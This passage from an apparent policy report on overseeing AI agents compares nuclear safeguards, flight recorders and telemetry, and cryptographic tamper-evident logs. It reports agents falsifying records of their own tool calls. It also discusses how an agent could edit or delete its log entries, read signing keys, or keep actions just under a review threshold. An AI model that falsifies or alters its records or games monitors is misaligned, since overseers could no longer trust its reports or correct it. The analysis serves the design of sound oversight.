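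Detection can still be useful after a month's delay. The agreements behind the inspections aim both to detect diversion and to deter it through the risk of early detection. A government that fears sanctions may hold back even if discovery would come too late to stop it from building a bomb. The same reasoning works fairly well for a company with a licence and a reputation to lose, but late detection does little to help recover a payment.

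The agency has also struggled to meet its goals. Cochran wrote that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, says that the agency cannot meet its goals at every facility and that many of the facilities covered pose very little risk. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained that the agency's implementation reports had stopped showing whether it met its goals (FDD 2017). If an AI company published a target for reporting delays but not its actual delays, outsiders would likewise be unable to tell whether it met the target.

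### Why sending more often can make information older

In *Real-time status*, Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012) asked how often a source should send updates to keep a distant recipient as well informed as possible. Researchers now study this question using the "age of information", the time since the source created the recipient's newest update. If an overseer's newest record is stamped 14:00 and it is now 14:07, the age is seven minutes. The age grows until a fresher record arrives, then drops to that record's age.

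When updates leave at regular intervals and all take equally long to arrive, the average age of the overseer's latest update is the delivery time plus half the interval. A five-minute feed with a one-minute delivery time has an average age of 3.5 minutes and a peak of six. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula in which the average depends on the squares of the gaps between updates, so long gaps count heavily and irregular updates raise the average. If the same feed sent updates at random moments, still five minutes apart on average, the average age would rise from 3.5 minutes to six.

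The survey also describes a measure that is more useful than the average age to an overseer with a deadline: the share of time during which the information's age exceeds a limit. With the 54-minute deadline from the payment example, and ignoring delivery time, a daily file would leave the overseer's information too old 96% of the time, while a half-hourly file would always keep it recent enough.

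Sending more often shortens the gaps, but it can also create a queue. Suppose that a monitor needs one minute on average to process a record and takes records in the order they arrive. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and processing times are both random, the average age is

> processing time × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the load, the arrival rate as a share of the monitor's capacity. The term 1/ρ is large when updates are rare, and the last term is large when the queue is long. At six records an hour the average age is 11 minutes, and at 32 an hour it falls to about 3.5. At 57 an hour, close to the limit of 60, it rises to about 20 minutes, so the overseer's newest information is older than at six an hour. The average age is lowest at a load of about 53%, which leaves the monitor idle almost half the time.

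Whether an overseer can rely on an agent's latest update alone depends mainly on what the update contains. *The Age of Information* (2016) assumes that a new update makes older ones unnecessary if it carries the full current state of its source. A running total of payments to new accounts meets this condition, but a log entry for a single payment doesn't, because it contains no information about an earlier fraudulent payment.

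A common remedy for congestion is to discard waiting updates whenever a fresher one arrives. In the simple model with random processing times, letting each new update displace the one being processed lowers the average age no matter how fast the source sends. A deployer could reasonably use this method for an overseer's dashboard, but using it for the log would destroy evidence.

The model's other assumptions fit only partly. It assumes that updates arrive independently of one another, but agents produce records in bursts, and a failing agent that keeps retrying may produce the most records just when a queue would do the most harm. The model also assumes a single processor, but a deployer can rent more computing power for its monitors. Network capacity is unlikely to be a limit either, since the full text traces of 60 payments an hour, at 200 kilobytes each, total only 12 megabytes.

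Queueing is a more serious problem for human reviewers, whose number a company can't quickly increase. Each alert needs an answer, so the relevant measure is the time an alert takes to clear, rather than the age of the newest one. Yates and colleagues note that this delay is shortest when the load is close to zero. Suppose a finance officer needs ten minutes per alert on average. In the same model, an alert takes 20 minutes to clear when three arrive per hour, and 100 minutes when 5.4 arrive. A faster feed that raises more alerts, many of them false, could therefore lengthen the total delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that governments treat a lengthening review time at an AI company as a sign that its reviewers are overwhelmed.

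### Harder cases for the rule

The deadline for reporting an irreversible action depends on how early the first sign of it appears. If the payment agent accepts a new account number on the first of the month and schedules the payment for the 15th, a nightly file leaves the manufacturer two weeks to act. If the agent reads the email and pays within the same second, even a continuous stream is too slow. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* concludes that the system must pause consequential actions before they take effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may fail when agents take irreversible actions.

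A pause works by lengthening the time to harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents, in response to the objection that harmful code could reach a product before anyone takes down the agent that wrote it. It proposes letting no code into anything important until it has passed a review, so that a slow human response no longer gives the code time to spread. If a problem is found later, staff trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, remove it from every build and check it again. The manufacturer could similarly hold the first payment to any changed account for two days. Even a daily batch would then usually leave time for review, though some honest suppliers would be paid late.

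Many actions fall between reversible and irreversible. Partnership on AI counts actions taken through outside services as reversible but notes that this can be conditional, as when a bank will cancel a payment only before it settles. To set a deadline for records to reach an overseer, a deployer needs to know how long an action can still be reversed and who must agree to reverse it.

Slow, accumulating damage may take months to cause harm, but it is hard to detect because no single record looks wrong. The IAEA distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes roughly a bomb's worth of material at once, from a protracted one, in which it takes small amounts over a longer period. The timeliness goals address only the first kind. To detect the second, inspectors compare the material a plant received with what it shipped and what remains, and these measurements have errors. Cochran estimated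 that at a pilot plant reprocessing 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the unexplained difference would be four to eight kilograms of plutonium. The agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. More frequent inspections do not by themselves make the measurements more accurate. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described disagreement over how to divide effort between timeliness and more sensitive detection.

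A payment agent can cause the same kind of loss. Suppose it overpays by an average of $2 per invoice, while legitimate differences in freight, rounding and exchange rates typically move an invoice by about $40 either way. By a common statistical standard (three standard errors), the overpayment becomes detectable only after about 3,600 payments. At 60 payments an hour, that takes 60 hours and loses $7,200, even if every record arrives instantly. Sending records in a daily batch adds at most $2,880. Comparing each invoice with the contract price might halve the ordinary variation, which would cut the required number of payments to 900 and the loss to $1,800, a saving of $5,400 and more than instant records would save over a daily batch.

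Some agents act faster than any person can review. Suppose a fault makes the payment agent send 3,000 payments an hour instead of 60, with one in 50 still going to the wrong account. Under the five-minute feed and two-hour review, the expected loss rises from $2,570 to $128,500. People could not review payments that quickly, but software can check each action. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), automatic checks took under half a millisecond for at least 99% of calls. Those tests used a stand-in for the language model and relied partly on simple pattern matching, so they show that software can apply fixed rules quickly, but not that it can quickly judge whether an email is genuine.

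Fixed rules can still limit the loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns can work before people understand the problem. A cap of 100 payments an hour would reduce the expected loss in this example to about $4,280. If the system also stopped the agent at the cap, the officer would decide whether to restart it, and a two-hour review would delay payments instead of letting losses continue. *Regulating AI Agents* cautions that oversight can be costly enough to defeat the purpose of using agents. A cap somewhat above the normal rate should rarely interfere with ordinary work, but it has to count all copies of the agent together, since 30 copies making 100 payments each would bring the total back to 3,000.

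## Recorders recovered after an accident and data sent during it

Aviation has the longest experience choosing between black-box recorders and telemetry. Airliners have carried protected recorders for decades, and since 2009 investigators, regulators and manufacturers have argued over how much data an aircraft should also send in flight.

A flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and the positions of the controls. US rules list 88 kinds of measurement for airliners built after August 2002, and the memory holds at least the last 25 hours. Almost all of these measurements come from the engines, displays and other systems rather than the recorder itself, an advisory committee to the US Federal Aviation Administration explains in the *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025). Adding one measurement to an existing design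 can therefore require new wiring and a new certification, and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The cockpit voice recorder, a separate device, keeps the sound from the pilots' microphones and the background sound of the cockpit. Many voice recorders hold only the last two hours, though newer ones hold 25.

Both devices keep their memory in an armoured case that has to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. A beacon on the outside sends out sound pulses under water.

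The memory usually survives, but investigators can still lack the data they need. They may never find the recorder, or it may have overwritten the data, because it records in a loop. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and its two-hour loop erased the crew's conversation from the emergency. A recorder also stops when it loses electrical power, which may happen well before the aircraft hits the ground.

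### Three accidents

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, which led the inquiry, had some evidence at once because the aircraft had automatically sent 24 short maintenance messages by satellite in its last five minutes. These showed that the airspeed readings had become inconsistent, which suggested that ice had blocked the airspeed probes. By the end of August, European regulators had ordered airlines using that type of probe to replace at least two of the three on each aircraft.

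The recorders took much longer to recover. Ships listened for their beacons from 10 June to 10 July 2009 but detected nothing. Searches with sonar and underwater vehicles followed in the summer of 2009 and the spring of 2010, according to the BEA's chronology. Searchers found the wreckage in April 2011 and recovered the recorders on 1 and 2 May, 23 months after the crash (BEA, 2012). The search cost about $40 million, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

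The recorders changed the explanation of the accident. After the airspeed readings failed, the autopilot disconnected and the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled and stayed stalled until it hit the sea. The maintenance messages contained nothing about how the pilots had used the controls. Those messages were enough to justify replacing a part, but investigators needed the full record to recommend changes to pilot training.

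Malaysia Airlines flight 370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people on board, disappeared from air traffic controllers' screens at 01:21 local time on 8 March 2014, about 40 minutes after leaving Kuala Lumpur for Beijing. Its transponder, which sends the aircraft's identity and altitude to radar stations, had stopped working. The aircraft turned back and flew on for about seven hours, while its satellite terminal exchanged brief signals with a ground station, the last at 08:19. The signals did not include a position, so engineers had to estimate the aircraft's path from their timing and frequency. Malaysia's investigators concluded in 2018 that they could not determine the cause of the disappearance. An FAA committee still listed the aircraft as missing in August 2025.

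Even if searchers had found the voice recorder quickly, it would probably not have explained why the aircraft turned back. It stored only the most recent two hours of sound, so if it kept running, it overwrote the sound from the turn several hours before the flight ended. The flight data recorder would still have covered the whole flight.

Investigators had both recorders from Jeju Air flight 2216 within hours of the crash. The Boeing 737 struck birds while approaching Muan in South Korea on 29 December 2024, landed without its wheels down and hit an embankment beyond the runway, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. According to the South Korean investigators' preliminary report, both recorders stopped at 08:58:50, and the aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57. The recorders therefore missed the last four minutes and seven seconds before the impact, the part of the flight investigators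 most needed.

Streaming would probably not have recovered those four minutes. In *Assess challenges and limitations of the two selected solutions*, a study of wireless transmission for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Lelièvre, Thomas and Delville (2021) point out that an aircraft's satellite equipment is not connected to the emergency electrical supply. Once the aircraft lost main power, a live stream would have ended at about the same moment as the recording. A battery in or near the recorder would have been more useful. An industry standard already calls for about ten minutes of independent power for voice recorders, but the Jeju aircraft was built in 2009, before such a supply became common. FlightGlobal reports that EASA also considered backup power for flight data recorders and decided it was not justified.

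### Sending data when a flight goes wrong

During the search for flight 447, the BEA set up an international working group (120 members, according to the Flight Safety Foundation) to look for better ways to protect flight data. The group compared the costs and benefits of the BEA's options, which included satellite transmission, new kinds of recorder and better beacons. A second study examined triggered satellite transmission, in which an onboard computer continuously checks a few measurements and starts sending data when it detects signs of an emergency.

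The candidate triggers were mostly physical conditions, such as extreme bank or pitch, abnormal speed, a stall warning, or imminent collision with the ground. The working group tested them on recorded data from past accidents and incidents. It concluded that tests based on a few measurements could detect all of these emergencies, and that designers could adjust the thresholds to keep false triggers rare. However, the group chose its tests knowing what had happened on those flights, and a future accident may not resemble any of them. On flight 370, triggers of this kind would probably have stayed inactive for hours, because the aircraft seems to have been flying normally apart from its route.

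The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2015), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, sent governments a specification that shows what a trigger needs besides a threshold. It covers how long a condition must last before the trigger goes off, so that one gust of wind doesn't start a rescue operation. It also covers automatic cancellation and "nuisance" triggers, which go off on a flight that is in no danger. European rules require a way to find out after an uneventful flight which condition caused the alert, so that the manufacturer can correct the fault.

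Nuisance triggers matter because accidents are rare. If a trigger went off wrongly only once in 100,000 flight hours, and the world's airliners flew 80 million hours a year, rescue centres would still receive 800 false alerts a year. With perhaps ten real alerts a year, about 99% of all alerts would be false.

The other constraint is warning time. Lelièvre and colleagues say designers aim for triggers that detect an emergency three or four minutes before it ends. On flight 447, a continuous stall warning began three minutes and 37 seconds before impact, so a stall trigger would have come close to that target. The maintenance messages show the satellite link worked for at least part of the fall.

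Three and a half minutes is enough time to send the last 20 minutes of flight data and cockpit sound, the least that investigators want. A typical flight data recorder takes in 1,024 12-bit values a second, or about 12 kilobits per second. Four channels of cockpit sound, at an assumed 64 kilobits per second each, would add 256 kilobits per second. At these rates, 20 minutes comes to about 320 megabits. Sending that takes 32 seconds at 10 megabits per second, the low end of the range that Lelièvre and colleagues expect. Reconnecting to a satellite takes another four to 30 seconds.

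The same study reports that switching from one satellite connection to another usually takes half a second at most, but can take two and a half to five minutes in the worst case, which could be as long as the emergency itself. The antenna also loses a satellite more than about 70 to 75 degrees from the point directly above it. If a satellite is 40 degrees from that point and the aircraft banks another 40 degrees away from it, the link fails. An aircraft in trouble is more likely to bank like this, so the trigger has to go off before the aircraft is badly out of control.

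### The rules that followed

The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the BEA asked ICAO and EASA to make triggered transmission mandatory as soon as possible on passenger flights over seas and remote areas. The transmissions were meant to help searchers find the aircraft, which takes far less data than explaining an accident.

Flight 447 had been reporting its position about every ten minutes when it crashed, so the search area was a circle with a radius of 40 nautical miles. Distress-tracking rules are now meant to place an accident site within six nautical miles, which makes the search area about 44 times smaller. To achieve this, an aircraft in distress sends its position, or information from which others can work it out, at least once a minute.

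ICAO has a separate standard, called timely recovery of flight recorder data, for the recorder's contents. An aircraft can meet it by transmitting the data or by carrying a deployable recorder, which separates from the aircraft in a crash, floats, and sends a radio signal. US law has its own version of this standard.

| Requirement | Aircraft covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Routine position report at least every 15 minutes | Large airliners, mainly over oceans | In force since 2018 |
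| Distress tracking, to within six nautical miles | Large airliners with a first airworthiness certificate from 1 January 2024 | Mandatory in the EU since 1 January 2025; countries including Canada, Singapore and Brazil have adopted or aligned with the standard |
| Timely recovery of recorder data (ICAO) | Designs over 27 tonnes with more than 19 passengers, submitted for approval from 1 January 2021 | In force, but only for new designs |
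| Recovery of flight data without an underwater search (US law of May 2024) | Airliners built from 1 January 2028 for US airlines' long flights over water | Legal deadline of May 2029; industry has asked for more time |

ICAO's rule on recorder data applies to new aircraft designs, not to every new aircraft. Manufacturers go on building a successful design for decades, so an airline can take delivery of a new aircraft that is exempt from the rule. The US law would cover such aircraft, but it requires only the flight measurements, while ICAO's rule also includes cockpit sound.

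The FAA's committee recommended asking Congress either to limit the US requirement to new designs or to delay it until the end of 2036 at the earliest. It did not expect technical standards for transmission until late 2026, and estimated that the industry would then need about ten years. It warned that the existing deadline would force everyone to use deployable recorders. The committee included airlines and manufacturers that would pay for the change, so its recommendation partly reflects their interests. But distress tracking did take well over a decade and was postponed three times.

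US law also requires the method of broadcasting an aircraft's final position to be tamper-resistant, which seems to be a response to the loss of flight 370. Nobody has established why that aircraft's transponder stopped, but a system meant to report a disappearance is of little use if the person or fault that causes the disappearance can also turn the system off.

### Why aircraft do not stream everything

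Bandwidth used to be the standard objection to continuous streaming. The company FLYHT told a UN meeting that streaming continuously from every aircraft was impractical and that triggers were "the only logical solution". FLYHT sells triggered streaming, so it had an interest in that conclusion, and satellite links have since improved. By the assumptions above, an aircraft's measurements and cockpit sound together need about 0.27 megabits per second, less than 3% of a 10-megabit link. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at once, their measurements, without cockpit sound, would need only about 120 megabits per second in total.

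Cost is now a weaker objection for the same reason, although it depends heavily on what the aircraft sends. The measurements take about 5.5 megabytes an hour and the sound about 115. At an assumed $1 per megabyte, an aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year would spend $22,000 to send its measurements and $460,000 to send the sound. An airline that already pays for fast passenger internet may pay much less for the additional traffic. ITU (2016), a study by a group at the UN's telecommunications agency, examined reusing commercial broadband for this purpose. Newer networks of low-orbiting satellites also cover polar regions that older networks could not reach.

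Streaming recorder data is therefore now more a choice than a technical problem. When CORDIS, the EU's research information service, asked Claude Pichavant of Airbus why aircraft don't constantly transmit it, he said they could. He described streaming as one of two current options for recovering flight data, and said airlines choose between them when they buy new fleets.

Protecting the data has not become easier. Pilots' unions worry about leaks of cockpit recordings, and streamed data may pass through satellites and ground stations under several countries' laws before anyone stores it. In *Scenario-based study of legal aspects*, de Courville, Foreman and Girault (2022) ask who should receive the data and how to stop the country that stores it from withholding it. They also suggest that rules may be needed to prevent accident investigators from having permanent access.

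Reliability is the best reason for keeping the physical recorder. Recorders typically run for more than 100,000 hours between failures. Lelièvre and colleagues expect a transmission system to be less reliable because it depends on a chain of routers, antennas, satellites and servers. The transmission equipment on the aircraft would not survive a crash or a serious fire. The industry standard therefore treats transmitted data as a supplement to the recorder on board.

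Streaming also adds little in most accidents, because investigators usually find the recorders within days or weeks and the stream would only duplicate their data. The case for streaming is strongest over deep water, but low-frequency beacons have made recorders easier to find there. These newer beacons can be heard from nearly ten nautical miles away, compared with about two for the older ones.

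### What carries over to software agents

The main reason for sending flight data by satellite was that recorders could be lost at sea. This reason mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, whose records are usually on a server in a known location. Agents' text traces are also small enough that bandwidth is not an obstacle. A deployer that sends an agent's records only when triggered should therefore do so to save reading time or protect confidentiality, and it can send the whole history of the job when a trigger goes off.

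Aviation is weak evidence about preventing harm as it happens. The chairs of the FAA's committee call flight recorders "forensic by nature". Distress tracking helps rescuers reach a crash, but nobody on the ground can take over the controls. An overseer can stop an agent, so a fast record could be worth considerably more to an overseer than to an airline.

Early data can also help prevent the next accident. The maintenance messages from flight 447 led airlines to fit new probes on other aircraft nearly two years before searchers recovered the flight recorders. Many copies of an agent can run on the same model with the same fault, so the next failure may be minutes away instead of months. This favours sending a short summary at once, even if the full explanation has to wait. The probes were only part of the explanation for the crash, so overseers should not assume that an early summary is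 complete.

Triggers transfer less well from aircraft to agents. Most aircraft emergencies sooner or later show up as an unusual speed, attitude or height, but a fraudulent payment may show no such sign, as with the altered supplier ledger. An aircraft also doesn't try to stay below a threshold. A fraudster who learns that the manufacturer reviews invoices over $10,000 can send one for $9,900, and a capable agent pursuing a goal of its own might do the same. False alarms are a problem in both fields. At 60 payments an hour, a trigger that misfires once in 1,000 payments would give the manufacturer's finance desk about ten false alerts a week, which is manageable. A large developer with millions of agent runs a day would get thousands of false alerts daily if its trigger misfired once in 1,000 runs.

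The trigger that transfers best to agents is a missing report. Flight 370 should have sent a routine maintenance report at 01:37, but it never arrived. Its absence would have been a reason to raise the alarm without knowing what had gone wrong, even though nothing on the aircraft had signalled an emergency. For an agent, the overseer's system can check for a record at fixed intervals and raise an alert when one is missing.

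A deployer can also make an agent stop working when its log stops, whereas the Jeju aircraft had to keep flying after its recorders lost power. The deployer can build the system so that each tool call goes ahead only after the logging service confirms that it has stored the record. A logging failure then halts the agent's work too, which is easy to accept for an agent that makes payments but harder for one that keeps a hospital's computers running.

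Agents are much easier to upgrade than aircraft because adding a field to an agent's log takes a software update rather than rewiring a fleet. The decade that airlines and manufacturers asked for would therefore be hard to justify for agents, though companies would still need time to agree on formats and on who receives the data.

An agent's log is less protected from the agent than a flight recorder is from the pilot. A pilot can cut power to a recorder by pulling a circuit breaker, but has no practical way to edit what is already in its memory during a flight. An agent with command-line access may be running under the same account as the program that writes its log, and could then delete or change entries, either because an attacker instructed it to or because it was clearing disk space. If the log leaves the machine once a night, the agent has up to 24 hours to alter an entry before anyone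 else has a copy. Sending each entry within a second reduces that time to at most a second. For agents, the risk that they will change or delete entries is a better argument for telemetry than the risk of losing the recorder, and it applies even if nobody reads the copy until months later.

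## Making a record hard to falsify

An investigator who opens the manufacturer's log after the misdirected payment may find an entry that was false when it was written, such as a claim that the agent had confirmed the new account with the supplier by phone. Someone may have changed an entry later, perhaps to add an approval the finance officer never gave. An entry may also be missing because someone deleted it or because the action never passed through the logging system. Cryptography is very effective against later changes and can expose many deletions. It does little about false entries and unlogged actions because it protects only the text it receives, whether or not that text is true.

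*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some OpenAI agents had falsified records of their own tool calls, on a small scale and in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A log that only resists later changes would preserve these false entries.

### Chaining entries together

Protecting a record from later changes starts with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short digest of fixed size. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches a given digest.

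In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries for the bad payment, with invented digests cut to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Digest of previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email gives a new account for the supplier | 0000 | 8c41 |
| 2 | New account does not match the ledger | 8c41 | e07b |
| 3 | Paid $1,000 to the new account | e07b | 35d9 |

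The logging program computes the last column from the content and the previous digest. Suppose an employee later edits entry 2 so that the account appears to match. The digest of entry 2 changes to, say, 19fa, but entry 3 still contains e07b, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 then follows an entry whose digest is 8c41.

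But the employee can repair the chain. He puts 19fa into entry 3 and recomputes its digest, which becomes b662. The digests now match, and an ordinary computer could repair a million entries this way in about a second. The forgery fails only if somebody outside his control has a copy of 35d9. A hash chain on its own therefore doesn't protect a log from the person who controls it. But because the latest digest depends on every earlier entry, an outsider needs to keep only 32 bytes to detect a change anywhere in the log.

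The last entry in a hash chain is a weak point, because no later entry contains its digest. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a simulated agent's log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final entry. It also never detected a fork, in which the log's owner keeps two complete versions and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so only a comparison with a digest published earlier can reveal the fork. These results follow almost directly from how hash chains work. They confirm that the software does its job but don't test it against an inventive attacker.

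### Proving one entry without the rest

An auditor checking one entry against the latest digest of a chain has to obtain every later entry. This is slow for a long log and exposes records unrelated to the investigation.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The logging program computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each neighbouring pair of digests. It repeats the pairing until only one digest, the root, is left. With four entries A, B, C and D, it combines the digests of A and B, and those of C and D, then combines the two results into the root. To prove that C is in the log, the manufacturer gives the auditor C, the digest of D, and the combined digest of A and B. The auditor computes the digest of C, combines it with the other two in order, and checks that the result equals the root.

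Doubling the size of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The manufacturer's agent makes 60 payments an hour with 20 tool calls each, so it would take about five weeks to fill such a log at one entry per tool call. The auditor could check any one of those calls without reading the others.

Adding entries changes the root, so logging systems usually close a tree after a set number of entries or a set time and start another. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the digest published for each batch of entries also depends on the previous batch's digest, so removing a whole batch leaves a visible gap.

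### Keys that a later intruder cannot recover

Anyone, including a forger, can compute an ordinary digest. A message authentication code is a kind of digest that requires a secret key, so a logging machine can use it to mark entries with seals that outsiders can't imitate. A verifier elsewhere with the same key can check the seals. But the key has to be on the logging machine, so an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key.

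In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a property called forward integrity, under which an intruder who steals the current key still can't alter entries from before the theft. In their scheme, as *EmLog* (2017) describes it, the machine regularly replaces its key, using a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and must then erase the old key. If the key changes every minute and an intruder breaks in at 15:00, he can compute the keys for 15:01 onwards but not the key for 14:59. The verifier has the starting key and can compute them all. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) later gave constructions with security proofs.

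In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey change the key after every entry. An intruder can then delete old entries but not replace them, and a trusted machine will discover the deletion the next time it communicates with the logging machine. They note that after a takeover, the intruder controls what the logging machine writes. They also note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires a physical medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

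*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) objects that forward integrity requires a verifier to recompute all the earlier keys to check one entry. This matters for the small devices the paper is about, but a server can recompute a million keys in about a second. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) notes another problem, which is that earlier designs detect tampering but don't help investigators extract the entries that nobody touched. The paper recommends combining tamper-evident logging with hardware that can't be rewritten, so that there are entries left to extract.

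The larger weakness for AI agents is that forward integrity assumes the machine is trustworthy until somebody breaks into it. A deployer that controls the machine from the start can keep a copy of the starting key and reseal any entry. An agent that runs under the same account as the logging program may be able to read each key before the program erases it. An entry is safe from either of them only once the entry, or a digest that depends on it, has left the machine.

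### How long an entry stays open to change

The sending interval therefore determines how long an entry can be changed without detection, even if the machine sends only a digest. *Accountability of Things* (2023), which proposes a logging scheme for smart devices, calls the delay between logging an event and sending it a "vulnerability window". Schneier and Kelsey describe the interval as something a system's designer can adjust. If the designer expects someone to take over the machine as often as once a minute, the machine should send its entries at least that often.

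For agents, a more useful guide is how soon a would-be forger learns that an entry is damaging. The manufacturer's staff might learn of the bad payment only when the real supplier complains weeks later, and by then a daily digest would have made any change to the entry detectable. But if a monitor alerts the staff within a minute of the payment, they could rewrite the entry that afternoon, before the day's digest is sent. Digests should therefore leave the company at least as fast as alerts reach its staff.

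The agent has the information immediately and could alter an entry with its next tool call, perhaps three seconds later, so the entry has to leave the machine before that call. A logging server inside the company is enough if the agent can't modify it. The manufacturer could send every entry to that server at once to guard against the agent, and send an outsider one digest a minute to guard against tampering by the manufacturer itself.

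Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of shorter windows when the outsider is a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. At one event per second, publishing a digest after every 1,000 events leaves a window of about 17 minutes and costs $0.23 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network. Publishing after every ten events cuts the window to ten seconds and raises the cost to $22.95 per 100,000 events. The manufacturer's agent produces an event every three seconds, so batches of ten would leave a 30-second window. Processing 100,000 payments would produce two million events, and publishing their digests in batches of ten would cost about $459, less than half a cent per payment. The estimate combines measured usage on a test network with assumed prices, and blockchain fees fluctuate. On the main Ethereum network, fees would be 3,000 times as high under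 the paper's assumptions.

Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, shows how a public log can manage this delay at a large scale. Websites prove their identity with certificates from companies called certificate authorities. If an authority mistakenly gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency places certificates in public logs, built as Merkle trees, where the bank can look for any it never requested.

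Authorities issue certificates constantly, and waiting for the tree to be rebuilt each time would slow them down. A log operator can instead immediately return a signed, time-stamped promise to add the certificate to the tree within a set period, called the maximum merge delay, which is commonly 24 hours. Browsers accept the certificate based on that promise, so a criminal could use a false certificate for up to a day before it has to appear in the tree, where the bank can find it.

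The log operator still can't leave the certificate out without being detected, provided that somebody keeps the signed promise and checks the log. Once the 24 hours are over, anyone who has the promise can show that the operator broke it. Some newer logs add the certificate before they reply, which removes the merge delay but makes the reply slightly slower.

An overseer of AI agents could divide the work the same way, signing and time-stamping each digest on arrival and combining the digests into a public tree later. The deployer could then prove that it reported on time, and the overseer could not deny having received the digest. A one-day merge delay would be acceptable because nobody needs the public tree to stop a payment.

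### Committing early and disclosing later

Schneier and Kelsey point out that their problem disappears if the logging machine has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, since it can send each entry there as soon as the entry is complete. Most AI agents have such a connection, but a deployer may trust an outside overseer to guard the log's integrity and still not want to hand over customers' emails and account numbers.

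A digest solves this because it fixes the content of a record without revealing it. The manufacturer could send an independent overseer one 32-byte root a minute, or about 46 kilobytes a day, however much the agent does. The emails, the reasoning and the account numbers would stay with the manufacturer. If a dispute arose six months later, the manufacturer would hand over the relevant entries with their proofs, and the overseer would check them against the roots it already held.

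A company can therefore commit to a record early without disclosing it early. It should send the digest within seconds or minutes, but the content can wait for an investigation, a court order or a scheduled audit. This weakens one common argument for giving outsiders a live feed, which is that the company might otherwise doctor its logs. Digests address that risk, but they can't help an overseer stop a fraudulent payment, since nobody can tell it from a normal one by its digest.

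A digest can reveal a short, predictable entry. Suppose an outsider knows that an entry consists of a supplier's name and an amount under $10,000. There are only a million possible amounts in whole cents for each supplier, so the outsider could compute all the digests for a given supplier in about a second and see whether one matches. Publishing only roots makes this harder, but a Merkle proof includes the digest of a neighbouring entry. The usual defence is to add a long random number to each entry before computing its digest.

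A dishonest deployer could also prepare two versions of its log, one with the officer's approval and one without, send both digests, and later produce whichever version suited it. Numbering the batches prevents this because, under the rules of the Agent Flight Recorder, the first digest for each batch counts and a conflicting one is evidence of misbehaviour. The deployer could instead send its digests late to gain more time to edit the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting this requires someone to watch whether digests arrive regularly. An independent overseer could do that without seeing any of the log's content.

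Most importantly, the content has to survive. If the manufacturer loses its records, or deletes them after the supplier complains, the digests prove that a log existed, but no one can recover its contents from them. A rule that requires digests would also need to set a minimum time for keeping the content and some consequence for a deployer that can't produce the entries behind a digest. Otherwise a deployer with something to hide would be better off destroying an entry than altering it.

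### Three designs for agents

Several recent systems apply these methods to AI agents. They differ mainly in whom they distrust.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system designed for cases where the company hosting the agent isn't trusted. Omega runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host can't read or alter it. The logging software runs inside the same machine but separately from the agents. Each stored entry includes a counter value, which shows if someone has replaced the log with an older copy. A user can also request a hardware-signed report of which software is running, to confirm that the log came from a genuine copy of Omega.

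Omega's other advantage is that its agents have no direct access to the network. They have to ask the platform to call a tool or contact another agent, and the platform checks each request against a policy and logs it. This gives an agent much less opportunity to act without being logged than if its own software decided what to log. However, the prototype did not include the hardware privilege levels meant to separate the agents from the platform. Bodea and colleagues estimate that adding them would slow agents by at most 0.03%, but a test of the full design would have to establish more than its speed.

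The Agent Flight Recorder is designed for cases where whoever controls the agent's machine, including its operator, may try to alter entries after they are complete. Its entries contain most of what an investigator needs, such as the policy in force, the person who approved an action, and the prompt that person saw, but they leave out the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because reasoning text varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a provider's ban on customer logging. These are reasons not to publish the reasoning, but a deployer that is allowed to keep it could store it privately and put its digest in the entry.

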